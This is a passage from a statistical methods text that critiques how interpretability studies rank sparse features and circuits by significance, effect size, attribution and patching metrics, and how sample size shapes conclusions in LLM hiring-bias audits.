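The test drops the second neuron, which is reasonable because a preference that large could easily arise by chance in 100 cases. But it keeps the first, which has almost no preference, and that is harder to justify because Saki Norouzi and colleagues wanted this step to retain only neurons with a strong association. They had already removed infrequent neurons, and they used the p-value only as a cutoff, so it didn't distort a ranking. But for very frequent neurons, a cutoff of 0.05 excludes almost nothing, so they would also need a minimum w.

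### Significant features and large differences in GPT-2

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for sparse features that fire differently when GPT-2 small, an early language model, makes a mistake. They used a standard puzzle in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small got 239 of the 300 prompts right and 61 wrong.

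For each of 24,576 features in one layer, they averaged the activation over the last three tokens of each prompt, then compared failures with successes using both Welch's t and Cohen's d. They applied a Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false finding among all the tests and here requires a p-value of about two in a million. After the correction, 146 features were significant, while 105 had an absolute d above 0.8.

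Welch's t and Cohen's d might pick different features because the audit's two groups differ in size, with 61 failures and 239 successes. Total sample size isn't the cause, since every feature had the same 300 prompts. Cohen's d pools the two standard deviations, giving more weight to the larger group, while Welch's t divides each group's variance by its own number of cases. A feature that varies mostly among the failures therefore gets a lower t than one with the same d that varies mostly among the successes. The table shows the calculation for these group sizes.

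| Where the feature's activation varies | t if d is 1 | Smallest d that passes the Holm correction |
|---|---|---|
| Only among failures | 3.5 | 1.50 |
| Equally in both groups | 7.0 | 0.75 |
| Only among successes | 13.8 | 0.38 |

A feature with a d of 1.4 can thus miss significance while one with a d of 0.4 passes. The feature with the largest d, number 17,491, had a d of 2.93 and a t of 11.4. Its t would have been about 20 if the two groups had equal spread, but the reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 6.9 among the failures and 1.7 among the successes, where the feature almost never fired.

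The reason was the word "keys". An automatic labelling system had described feature 17,491 as responding to cryptographic keys, but in this dataset the feature fired when John gave Mary "the keys". GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys and on 19 of the other 255. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the feature was causing these failures, but ablating it reduced the number of correct answers on the keys prompts from three to two.

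The feature's d of 2.93 is misleading in another way. If activations were normally distributed, it would correspond to an AUROC of 0.98. The actual AUROC was 0.84, because the feature did not activate on 19 of the 61 failures and so couldn't separate them from the successes. For a measurement that is usually zero, AUROC is less misleading than d.

The ranking was also unstable. The ten largest d values ran from 2.66 to 2.93, each with a standard error of around 0.19 even under textbook assumptions. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi regenerated the prompts with four other random seeds, a different feature came first each time, although the model still failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts. The finding about keys is solid, but it concerns one object out of eight. For a general claim about why GPT-2 small fails at this task, the true sample size is closer to the number of objects than to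 the number of prompts.

Without the keys prompts, only 19 failures remained. Five features were still significant, and 31 had a d above 0.8. With so few failures, a feature with equal spread in both groups would need a d of about 1.6 to pass the Holm correction, but the largest d was 1.4. The five that passed must therefore have varied less among the failures than among the successes.

That pattern can arise by chance. A feature that fires at the same strength on 20% of prompts, and has no connection with failure, has about a 1.4% chance of not firing on any of the 19 failures. If that happens, its standard deviation among the failures is zero, so Welch's test treats the failures' average as known exactly and gives a t of about 7.7, which is enough to pass. Among 100 such features, one or two would be false findings, though the correction is meant to make even one unlikely among all 24,576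 features. Some of the five may have arisen this way. A permutation test, which shuffles the prompts' labels many times and recalculates the statistic each time, would avoid the problem.

### Counting only the tokens where a feature fires

The audit included the zeros, so every feature had the same number of observations. An analyst might instead leave out the zeros to measure how strongly a feature fires when it does. The number of observations then depends on how often the feature fires, just as it depends on frequency for words.

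Suppose an analyst has 500,000 tokens of legal text and 500,000 of medical text. A common feature fires on 10% of the tokens in each, giving 50,000 observations per group, and a rare one fires on 0.01%, giving 50. If the common feature has a d of 0.05 and the rare one a d of 1, their t values are 7.9 and 5.0. Ranking by t puts the common feature first, although its effect size is a twentieth of the rare one's.

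Putting the zeros back makes n equal, but it makes rare features look useless because nearly all their values are zero in both groups. If a feature fires at a constant strength on a share p of the legal tokens and never on the medical ones, its d is √(2p/(1 − p)). That is 0.47 when p is 10% and 0.014 when p is 0.01%, although both features respond only to legal text. AUROC has the same weakness, at 0.55 for the first feature and 0.50005 for the second.

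The analyst can reduce this problem by treating each text as one observation and recording the feature's highest activation in it. A feature that fires independently on each token with probability 0.01% would appear in about 10% of 1,000-token legal texts, which raises its d to 0.46. Using one observation per text also accounts for the correlation between tokens in the same text. The analyst can instead report how often the feature fires in each group and how strongly it fires when it does, with an interval for each.

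### An effect size calculated on the selected features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed the risk of false findings among thousands of features. The study used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a knockoff, an artificial variable with the same pattern of correlations as the original but no information of its own about whether a review is positive. A regression then predicted whether reviews were positive from all 512 features and their knockoffs. Each feature's score, W, is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient.

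A useless feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. Enkhbayar aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 10%. The method chooses the lowest cutoff for which

(1 + number of features with W at or below −cutoff) / (number with W at or above the cutoff) ≤ 0.1.

The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. By this formula, at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. Pure noise would have produced about the same number of features at each extreme, so the imbalance is good evidence that many of the 129 carry information about the label. The guarantee isn't exact, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution and the activations of sparse features are far from normal.

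Enkhbayar also reports a Cohen's d of 1.79 between the W scores of the selected and rejected features, and interprets it as a large and meaningful separation. But the selected features are by definition those with the highest W, so the two groups had to differ. Even if the scores were random draws from a normal distribution, selecting the top 25% would give a d of about 2.7, more than the study found.

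The study's other measure is the ratio of the average selected score to the average absolute value of the rejected scores, which was 5.4. This measure is circular in the same way, because the cutoff would inflate the ratio even if no feature were useful. Normal noise would give a ratio of only about 2, though, so the scores do have a long upper tail.

A fair effect size has to be measured on data that wasn't used to select the features. Enkhbayar could have selected features on half the sentences and used the other half to measure how much accuracy falls without them. Instead, Enkhbayar reports an accuracy of 77.4% on the sentences used to fit the regression. Enkhbayar also concludes that the 75% of features the method rejected carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false findings among the features it selects but not the number of useful features it misses.

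### Features with large effects that respond to the wrong thing

Ranking by effect size on a sound sample can still pick the wrong features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, followed the usual procedure for finding features that represent reasoning. They compared texts containing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, recorded each feature's highest activation in each 64-token piece, and ranked the features by d. Across fourteen main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the top 100 features had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043, which most researchers would call medium to large.

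They then took the tokens that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If a feature responds to reasoning, adding a word such as "wait" to a passage that contains no reasoning shouldn't activate it. But between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features became significantly more active, depending on the combination. That range includes features whose activation rose by a d of only 0.2. Between 23% and 66% of the top 100 rose by 0.8 or more.

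These figures may be somewhat high, because Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by whichever had the strongest effect. The effects were also much weaker in two older Gemma models, where at most 8% of the features rose by 0.8 or more. Even so, many features near the top of the ranking clearly respond to particular words.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparse features might favour such words. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts, each of size 1. One is a cue, such as "wait", that always points in the same direction. The other is the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, so its typical size in each is 0.1. In their simplified model, the penalty that keeps features sparse reduces the size in every direction by a fixed amount and sets anything smaller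 than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7, while less than 0.3% of the content's squared size remains. Real autoencoders are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present the model as a motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of training.

For features that didn't respond to inserted tokens, they asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. None of the 248 features they examined in the main experiments passed. The test is demanding, because Gemini could try up to ten times and a feature had to track reasoning whatever the wording. A feature that fails isn't a pure detector of reasoning, but it may still play some part in it. In a small steering experiment, strengthening the top three features never improved the model's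 accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks.

Changing the measure of effect size did not help. For one model and layer, Ma and colleagues repeated the ranking with AUROC and with the ratio of how often each feature fired on the two kinds of text. The three lists overlapped substantially, and inserted tokens activated 95% of the features chosen by AUROC and 96% of those chosen by the frequency ratio, compared with 90% of those chosen by d. All three measures accurately describe how feature activity differs between the two sets of texts. But one of the reasoning datasets consisted of mathematics problems, which differ from web pages in subject and style as well as in reasoning. To isolate reasoning, an analyst would have to compare texts that share a subject and style but differ in whether they contain reasoning.

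## How should the causal effect of a component be measured?

Suppose a sparse feature tends to be more active when a model gives the right answer. An analyst might want to know whether this association is real, how strong it is, or how much the answer would change if someone switched the feature off. Significance scores and effect sizes such as d and AUROC describe the association. They don't measure the effect of switching the feature off, and collecting more data of the same kind may never reveal it.

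### What natural text leaves undetermined

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, study what happens when someone makes a specified edit to a model's activations. They define the edit's intervention attribution as

attribution = average over prompts of (edit × gradient).

To calculate an attribution, the analyst multiplies the edit (the amount by which they change an activation) by the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that activation), then averages the results over prompts. If the edit changes several activations, the analyst adds up their products for each prompt before averaging. For example, switching a feature off might lower an activation by 3 on one prompt, where the gradient is 0.1, and do nothing on another, where the feature was already inactive. The products are −0.3 and 0, so the attribution is −0.15. Gradients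 take little compute because one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives them for every activation at once.

The analyst needs the gradient because a regression slope can be large even for an activation that has no effect on the output. Suppose a model has two activations that are always equal in natural text, and its output is the second one. Regressing the output on the first activation gives a slope of exactly 1 and a perfect correlation. But adding 1 to the first activation while leaving the second alone doesn't change the output, so the first activation's gradient is 0, and so is its attribution.

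A second model outputs the first activation. On natural text the two models give identical outputs, so every correlation, t statistic, d and AUROC is identical too. Yet the same edit raises the second model's output by 1. A model that mixed the two activations in other proportions could have any attribution and still give the same outputs on natural text.

Guo and colleagues prove that no score computed from natural activations and outputs can determine the size, or even the sign, of an edit's effect if the edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which natural prompts don't vary. The proof assumes that the analyst knows nothing else that would rule out the alternative models. In the experiments, they compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared the same task, answer and length. The activations in each group therefore varied in at most ten directions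 out of hundreds or thousands, and the typical steering edit lay almost entirely outside them. Larger groups would cover more directions, so that last result is due more to the small groups than to the models.

### How far association and effect differ

Guo and colleagues tested four language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B), each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer, on eleven tasks that included naming a country's capital and subtracting two-digit numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to evaluate them. They selected features with FDFI, which divides each feature's estimated importance by the standard error of that estimate, so the result is a significance score.

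For each selected feature, Guo and colleagues fitted a probe by linearly regressing the answer's log-probability on how strongly the activations at the last token pointed in the feature's direction. The probe's coefficient is an estimate of how much steering with the feature should change the output. The median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of that coefficient, depending on the model, so the probe typically overstated the effect by a factor of 22 to 36. Noise in the coefficients is unlikely to explain ratios this small. When they simulated data in which the true coefficient equalled the attribution, none of the 20,000 simulated medians was as small as the real one.

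The probe and the attribution can differ because a regression fits one slope across prompts that may be far apart, while the gradient measures the response close to each prompt. Other activations also correlate with the feature in natural text, as in the two-activation example, so the probe's coefficient for the feature includes their effects. Each of these errors was typically 40% to 90% as large as the coefficient.

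Ablation makes a larger edit on some prompts than on others, so the order of multiplying and averaging matters. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 and its gradient is 0.5 on one prompt in ten, and both are zero on the rest. The average activation is 1 and the average gradient is 0.05, so multiplying the averages gives a predicted fall in the output of 0.05. Multiplying on each prompt and then averaging gives the correct attribution, a fall of 0.5. Multiplying the averages is especially prone to error for rarely active features.

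For small steering edits, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. This is nearly true by definition, since a gradient is the effect of a very small change and these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Ablating single features was a harder test. Where ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

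The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there. Guo and colleagues counted those predictions as wrong, which is why the probe did worse than a coin toss. For a fairer comparison, they also tried probes that averaged over all the prompt's tokens. These rarely missed an edit completely, but they still overstated the attribution by an average factor of about 3 to 18 and often had the wrong sign. The gradient was less reliable for size than for sign. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at over 0.9 in GPT-2 and Llama, but at only about 0.6 in the Gemma models.

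### Choosing features to edit

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score changes which features an analyst would pick. For 28 combinations of model and task, they used six different rules to choose sets of up to ten features, then set the features in each set to zero on prompts that weren't used to choose them. The table gives the average size of the change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations. These averages are calculated from the figures they report for each model.

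| Rule for choosing features | Average effect of ablation | Attribution's lead (95% interval) | Combinations where attribution led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | | |
| FDFI score | 0.58 | 0.49 (−0.18 to 1.44) | 23 of 28 |
| Difference in mean activation | 0.35 | 0.72 (0.06 to 1.80) | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 0.93 (0.28 to 2.12) | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.95 (0.29 to 2.15) | 28 of 28 |
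| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 1.06 (0.37 to 2.30) | 28 of 28 |

The rank test and the difference in means both compared the prompts with the highest and lowest log-probabilities. Every feature was tested on the same prompts, so unequal sample sizes don't explain the rank test's poor result. Like the Wilcoxon test for words, the rank test orders features by AUROC, so switching from p-values to AUROC would hardly have helped. The difference in means probably did better because setting a feature to zero is a larger edit when its activations are large.

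Attribution's lead over FDFI is uncertain, and on the smaller Gemma model the FDFI sets had the larger effects. FDFI also had more prompts to learn from than the other rules. The larger Gemma model accounts for most of attribution's average lead, and attribution was the only rule designed to maximise the effect the test measured. That advantage is fair if the analyst wants a large effect, though large effects aren't always useful.

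FDFI was better at finding candidates than at ordering them. Guo and colleagues steered with each feature it had selected by one standard deviation. In all 28 combinations of model and task in this test, the feature with the largest attribution also had the largest effect per unit of steering. The feature with the highest FDFI score had the largest effect in four combinations, and a feature picked at random would have it in about three.

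Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which the larger Gemma model gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Of the 39 features that FDFI selected for this task, feature 102,779 ranked first with a score of 12.2, and feature 99,439 ranked 23rd with 6.5. Ablating the top feature raised the probability only to 35.3%, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The gradient had predicted both probability changes closely. Yet ablating the top feature changed the activations four times as much. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, the lower-ranked feature again had the larger effect, but its effect was only 1.4 and 0.7 percentage points. They chose the example afterwards, using a rule that admitted only cases where attribution had done better, so it isn't additional evidence.

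Attribution is a linear approximation of the output around the current activations, so it becomes less accurate as the edit grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by an amount equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was wrong by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI features. At five times that amount, the share was 65% to 74%. An analyst can use gradients to screen thousands of features, but should then make the actual edit, at the strength intended for use, on the few that matter.

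### Measuring the change in the output

The ranking of components can also depend on how researchers measure the change in the output. Many common measures come from activation patching, in which a researcher copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a procedure with three runs. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. If the model's output moves towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark.

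A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the clean run gives "Paris" 80%, "Rome" 2% and all other tokens 18%, while the corrupted run gives them 4%, 16% and 80%. Patching component A adds 2 to the logits of both cities, while patching component B adds 1 to the logit of "Paris" alone.

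| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | rise in the probability of "Paris" | 9.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Loss | fall in −ln(probability of "Paris") | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| KL divergence | fall in Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the clean run's probability for each outcome and q is the other run's | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Logit difference | rise in logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" | 0 | 1.00 |
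| Fraction restored | rise in logit difference, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs | 0% | 20% |

A ranks first on the first three measures and has no effect on the last two. It makes the model more likely to name a city but doesn't help it choose the right one. B is therefore more relevant to an analyst studying how the model recalls where a landmark is. An analyst who wants to know what the model needs to predict text in general should use the loss or KL divergence and rank A first.

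Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Components mostly add to logits, and adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even worse for ranking, because it ignores any change too small to alter the top answer. But a patch that damages the model can lower the logit for "Rome", which raises the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" without raising the logit for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

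Probability and logit difference have ranked the same components in different orders. Zhang and Nanda patched layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token of a subject, such as a landmark's name, and at the tokens in the middle of the name. When they corrupted the prompt with random noise, patching the last token had 1.74 times the effect of patching the middle tokens by probability, but 0.77 times by logit difference. When they instead replaced the name with another one, the last token had the larger effect by both measures.

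Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads, which move information between tokens, in GPT-2 small on the puzzle about John and Mary. One head is known to push the model away from the right name. But the corrupted run gave that name a probability of only 3%, so patching could lower it by at most three percentage points, and the head went unnoticed. Logit difference and KL divergence both detected it.

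The fraction restored can be badly misleading on a single prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) used it to test circuits, small parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a task. A circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour has a fraction of 1. On one grammar prompt, some circuits' fractions differed from 1 by about 80. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that such extreme values usually arise when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, which makes the denominator close to zero.

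For example, if the gap between the runs is 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit, the fraction (the circuit's gap divided by the full model's) is 21, although the circuit is off by only 0.2. If the gaps are 0.8 and 0.4, the fraction is 0.5, which looks more reasonable, but the error is twice as large. An analyst can largely avoid such misleading fractions by averaging the gaps over many prompts before dividing.

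### What to put in the component's place

An ablation's effect depends on what replaces the component's activation. Suppose one neuron's activation is always 10, another's is 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the rest, and each neuron adds its activation to the output. Replacing the activations with zero changes the output by 10 for the constant neuron and by an average of 2 for the variable one. Replacing them with their averages changes the output by 0 for the constant neuron and by 2 for the variable one, which reverses their ranking.

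The constant neuron carries no information about the prompt, but later layers may still depend on its output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for most activations. They generally prefer patching in activations from another prompt, which removes only the information that differs between the two prompts and is less likely to put the network into a state it never reaches naturally. This may be part of why Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a much smaller gap between selected and random units when they replaced activations with averages.

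For a sparse feature, zero means that the feature is inactive. Mean ablation weakens the feature where it is active but also switches it on slightly everywhere else, including on unrelated texts.

The measured effect also depends on the direction of patching. If a model needs both of two components to answer correctly, restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one in a clean run makes the answer wrong. If either component is enough, the results are reversed. Some networks also have backup components that become active when a researcher disables the main one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation would show only about 30% of the main component's usual contribution. A small ablation effect therefore shows that the model can do without the component, but the model may still use it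 when nothing is ablated.

### Comparing edits across models

The units of an edit can also make comparisons misleading. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built steering directions for concepts such as Paris by subtracting a model's average activations on neutral sentences from its average on sentences about the concept. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations on neutral prompts. When they used the same multiple in every model, the effect on the probability of the target word grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, so larger models seemed easier to steer.

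But at the same multiple, the added vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activations' length across models, with no clear relationship to model size. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore set the vector's length to a fixed fraction of the activations' length. They also chose the best layer and strength for each model on some concepts and measured the effect on others. Their new outcome was how much steering raised the log-probability of the target's words relative to those of a control, such as Tokyo. Steering still worked in every model, but the growth with model size was no longer statistically significant. The effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73.

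Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that correcting any one of the three choices (the units, the layer and strength, or the outcome) makes the trend disappear. Their evidence is mixed. They varied the first two separately but used the new outcome in all four combinations. Even with the original units and a fixed layer and strength, the slope was 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62. The estimated slope was no smaller with all three corrections than with only the outcome corrected, and a slope that isn't significant may still be real. The better argument for scaling the edits is that the original edits differed more than twofold in relative length.

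The same study measured how well single neurons picked out a concept with d′, which is similar to Cohen's d. In one representative model, the best neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data that Wu, Zhao and Chen had used to find them, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than the values for made-up concepts. If activations are normally distributed, a d′ of 2 still means an AUROC of 0.92, yet holding such a neuron at a high activation degraded the model's text instead of making the model write about the concept. Steering with a direction that involved many neurons did make it write about the concept.

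The way researchers rank neurons can also change the conclusion of an ablation study. Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, an estimate of each neuron's effect. Ablating the top Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the top English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They then ranked neurons in nine models by how differently they fired in the two languages, which is a measure of association. With this ranking, ablation harmed the target language significantly more in seven of the nine models for each language, so the apparent difference between Chinese and English depended on the ranking method.

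### How much the effects vary

A component's effect can vary a lot from one prompt to another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the effect of every edge (a connection between components) in GPT-2 small by patching one edge at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a fast gradient approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

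Variation between prompts matters less when edges are ranked by average effect, because averaging reduces it. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is a tenth of the mean. But researchers usually keep the edges above some cutoff and call them the circuit, so a tiny change in an edge's average can decide whether it is included. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a new circuit from each. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges they shared divided by the number in either, was 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is above 0.8.

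The circuit found also depends on the researchers' choices. For one task in a small Llama model, the method found 28 edges with mean ablation and 16 with patching. The reported overlap of 0.57 implies that all 16 were among the 28. But when Méloux and colleagues used patching and also took the median effect over prompts instead of the sum, they found ten edges, only about three of which were among the 28. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which tested one model on one task, found that circuits changed with the ablation method, the metric and other reasonable choices, but were still more stable than random circuits of the same size.

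Better estimates can remove some of this variation. The standard gradient method moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step, then add the results. For example, if the gradient is 1 in the first of two steps and 0 in the second, and the activation changes only in the second step, by 10, the standard method gives 5 and theirs gives 0. Circuits found with their method were at least as stable across samples of prompts as those found with the standard method, and often more stable.

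A component's effect can also vary because the model itself uses different components for different prompts. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that differently worded prompts for the same grammar task fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. An average over both groups describes neither well, so an analyst should report the effects for each wording separately.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that future methods could favour edges whose effects are consistent across prompts. This would suit an analyst who wants a mechanism that works the same way everywhere, but it could also rank a tiny, steady effect above a much larger one that varies. Dividing by the standard deviation caused the same problem at the courier company.

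## Why do large audits of model behaviour find significant differences almost everywhere?

An auditor can test a language model on as many fictitious job applications as the budget allows, whereas a researcher testing employers for discrimination has to send applications out and wait for replies. The auditor therefore chooses the sample size, which largely determines whether a small difference will be significant. Many audits also compare matched pairs of applications, which makes them even more sensitive to small differences.

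### Identical applications with different names

In a paired audit, the auditor gives the model two applications that are identical except for one cue, such as the applicant's name. The model judges each application separately, for example by answering yes or no to an interview. Suppose N pairs each contain one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name. In b of them only the White-sounding name gets a yes, and in c of them only the Black-sounding name does. The gap between the two success rates is

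gap = (b − c) / N.

This is a raw effect, in percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether it is zero, using only the pairs that got different answers. If the model had no preference, each of those pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and b − c would have a standard deviation of √(b + c). The test statistic is therefore

z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

If an audit has 24,024 pairs, with b = 400 and c = 300, the gap is 0.42 percentage points and z is 3.8, which is highly significant. With a tenth of the data, b is 40 and c is 30. The gap is the same, but z is 1.2, so the auditor would report no significant difference.

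Pairing the applications accounts for much of this sensitivity. Suppose the model accepts about 30% of applications. If the auditor had compared 24,024 applicants with White-sounding names to 24,024 unrelated applicants with Black-sounding names, the same gap would have a z of only 1.0. Matching the applications raises z as much as collecting about 14 times as many unmatched ones would.

The z-score also equals gap × √(N/q), where q is the share of pairs in which the model's two answers differ. A model that seldom changes its answer therefore gets a larger z than one that changes it often but has the same gap, even if the auditor tests both on the same pairs.

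### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large audit of fourteen language models. They took 6,006 entry-level job postings from the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Because the temperature was set to 0, repeating a question would have added almost no information, so the extra data had to come from new postings and applicants.

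The table shows three of the models. The z values, and the intervals for Llama and Gemma, follow from the reported gaps and counts.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Names favoured | Gap in percentage points | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,396 | White | 2.12 | 1.82 to 2.43 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 | Black | 3.01 | 2.52 to 3.50 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 | Black | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.86 | 6.9 |

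Sorting by z would put GPT-3.5 first, although Llama's gap is about 40% larger. Llama gave different answers to 15% of the pairs and GPT-3.5 to 6%, so GPT-3.5's gap is estimated more precisely. Gemma's gap is less than a quarter of Llama's, but its z is more than half of Llama's. Every model judged the same pairs, so sample size can't explain these mismatches between gap and z.

Ten of the fourteen gaps were significant at the 0.05 level. GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Seven of the other nine significant gaps were about one percentage point or less. Two of those seven, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after a correction for testing fourteen models. Gemini's gap was 0.37 points, and its p-value of 0.041 implies an interval from almost nothing to about 0.7. For comparison, Gao and colleagues cite a field experiment in which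 large American employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

In a similar comparison of men and women, with 48,048 pairs per model, eleven of thirteen gaps were significant. Of these, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, and the other ten models favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points. Reporting only that 21 of the 27 tests were significant would not distinguish a gap of 0.18 points from one of 5.80.

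Because each posting supplied four pairs, the researchers also checked whether the results held when they resampled whole postings. Every result that had been significant at the 0.001 level stayed so. For GPT-3.5, the resulting interval is almost exactly as wide as the one McNemar's test implies, as expected from a paired design.

### A third of a point out of 100

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. It assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, rather than using pairs, so that the groups would be alike on average. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower, all with p-values below 0.001.

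With about 180,000 résumés each for men and women, a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations (d = 0.01) is enough to give a t-statistic of 3. A small p-value is therefore little evidence that a difference is large enough to affect anyone. An and colleagues estimated the practical effect by supposing that an employer accepts every candidate who scores at least 80, about 35% of them. Under that rule, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted than similar White men, while White women were 1.4 points more likely and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

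A difference of 0.3 points can affect that many people because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average drop of 0.3 could mean that 6% of candidates lost five points each, and those who fell from 80 to 75 would be rejected. If the scores followed a normal curve, a change of 1.4 percentage points at this cutoff would correspond to a d of about 0.04.

An and colleagues also drew a random fifth of the résumés 500 times and repeated the analysis on each draw. The average estimate for Black women was still 0.38, although the t-statistic in each draw would typically be smaller. They later extended the study to five models. All five scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' summary of their *PNAS Nexus* paper.

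Much smaller audits can find much larger effects. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 120 scores per group from six models and found that subtly exclusionary language in job adverts lowered scores by 0.73 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is more than twice as many points as An and colleagues found, on a scale about a tenth as long.

### Counting significant tests

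Many audits run the same test on several models, occupations or prompts and report the share of results that were significant. That share depends on how much data each test had as well as on how biased the models are. The table shows the share of tests expected to be significant at the 0.05 level if the true effect is the same in every test.

| True d | 100 cases per group | 1,000 cases per group | 10,000 cases per group |
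|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 94% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When d is 0.1, an auditor can find 11% or nearly 100% of differences significant by changing only the sample size. Comparing these shares across audits can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with a d of 0.02 gets a share of 29% in an audit with 10,000 cases per group, while a model with five times that effect gets 11% in an audit with 100 cases per group.

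Running more tests can also increase the share of models counted as biased, if one significant result is enough to count. *JobFair* (2024) reports that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. If an auditor ran four independent tests on an unbiased model at the 5% level, without correcting for multiple testing, the chance of at least one significant result would be 19%.

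### What "85% of the time" means

The best-known share of significant results comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). The abstract reports that three models significantly favoured White-associated names "in 85.1% of cases". Each case is a chi-square test for one model and one occupation, not a job application or a hiring decision. Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests, so 85.1% is 23 tests.

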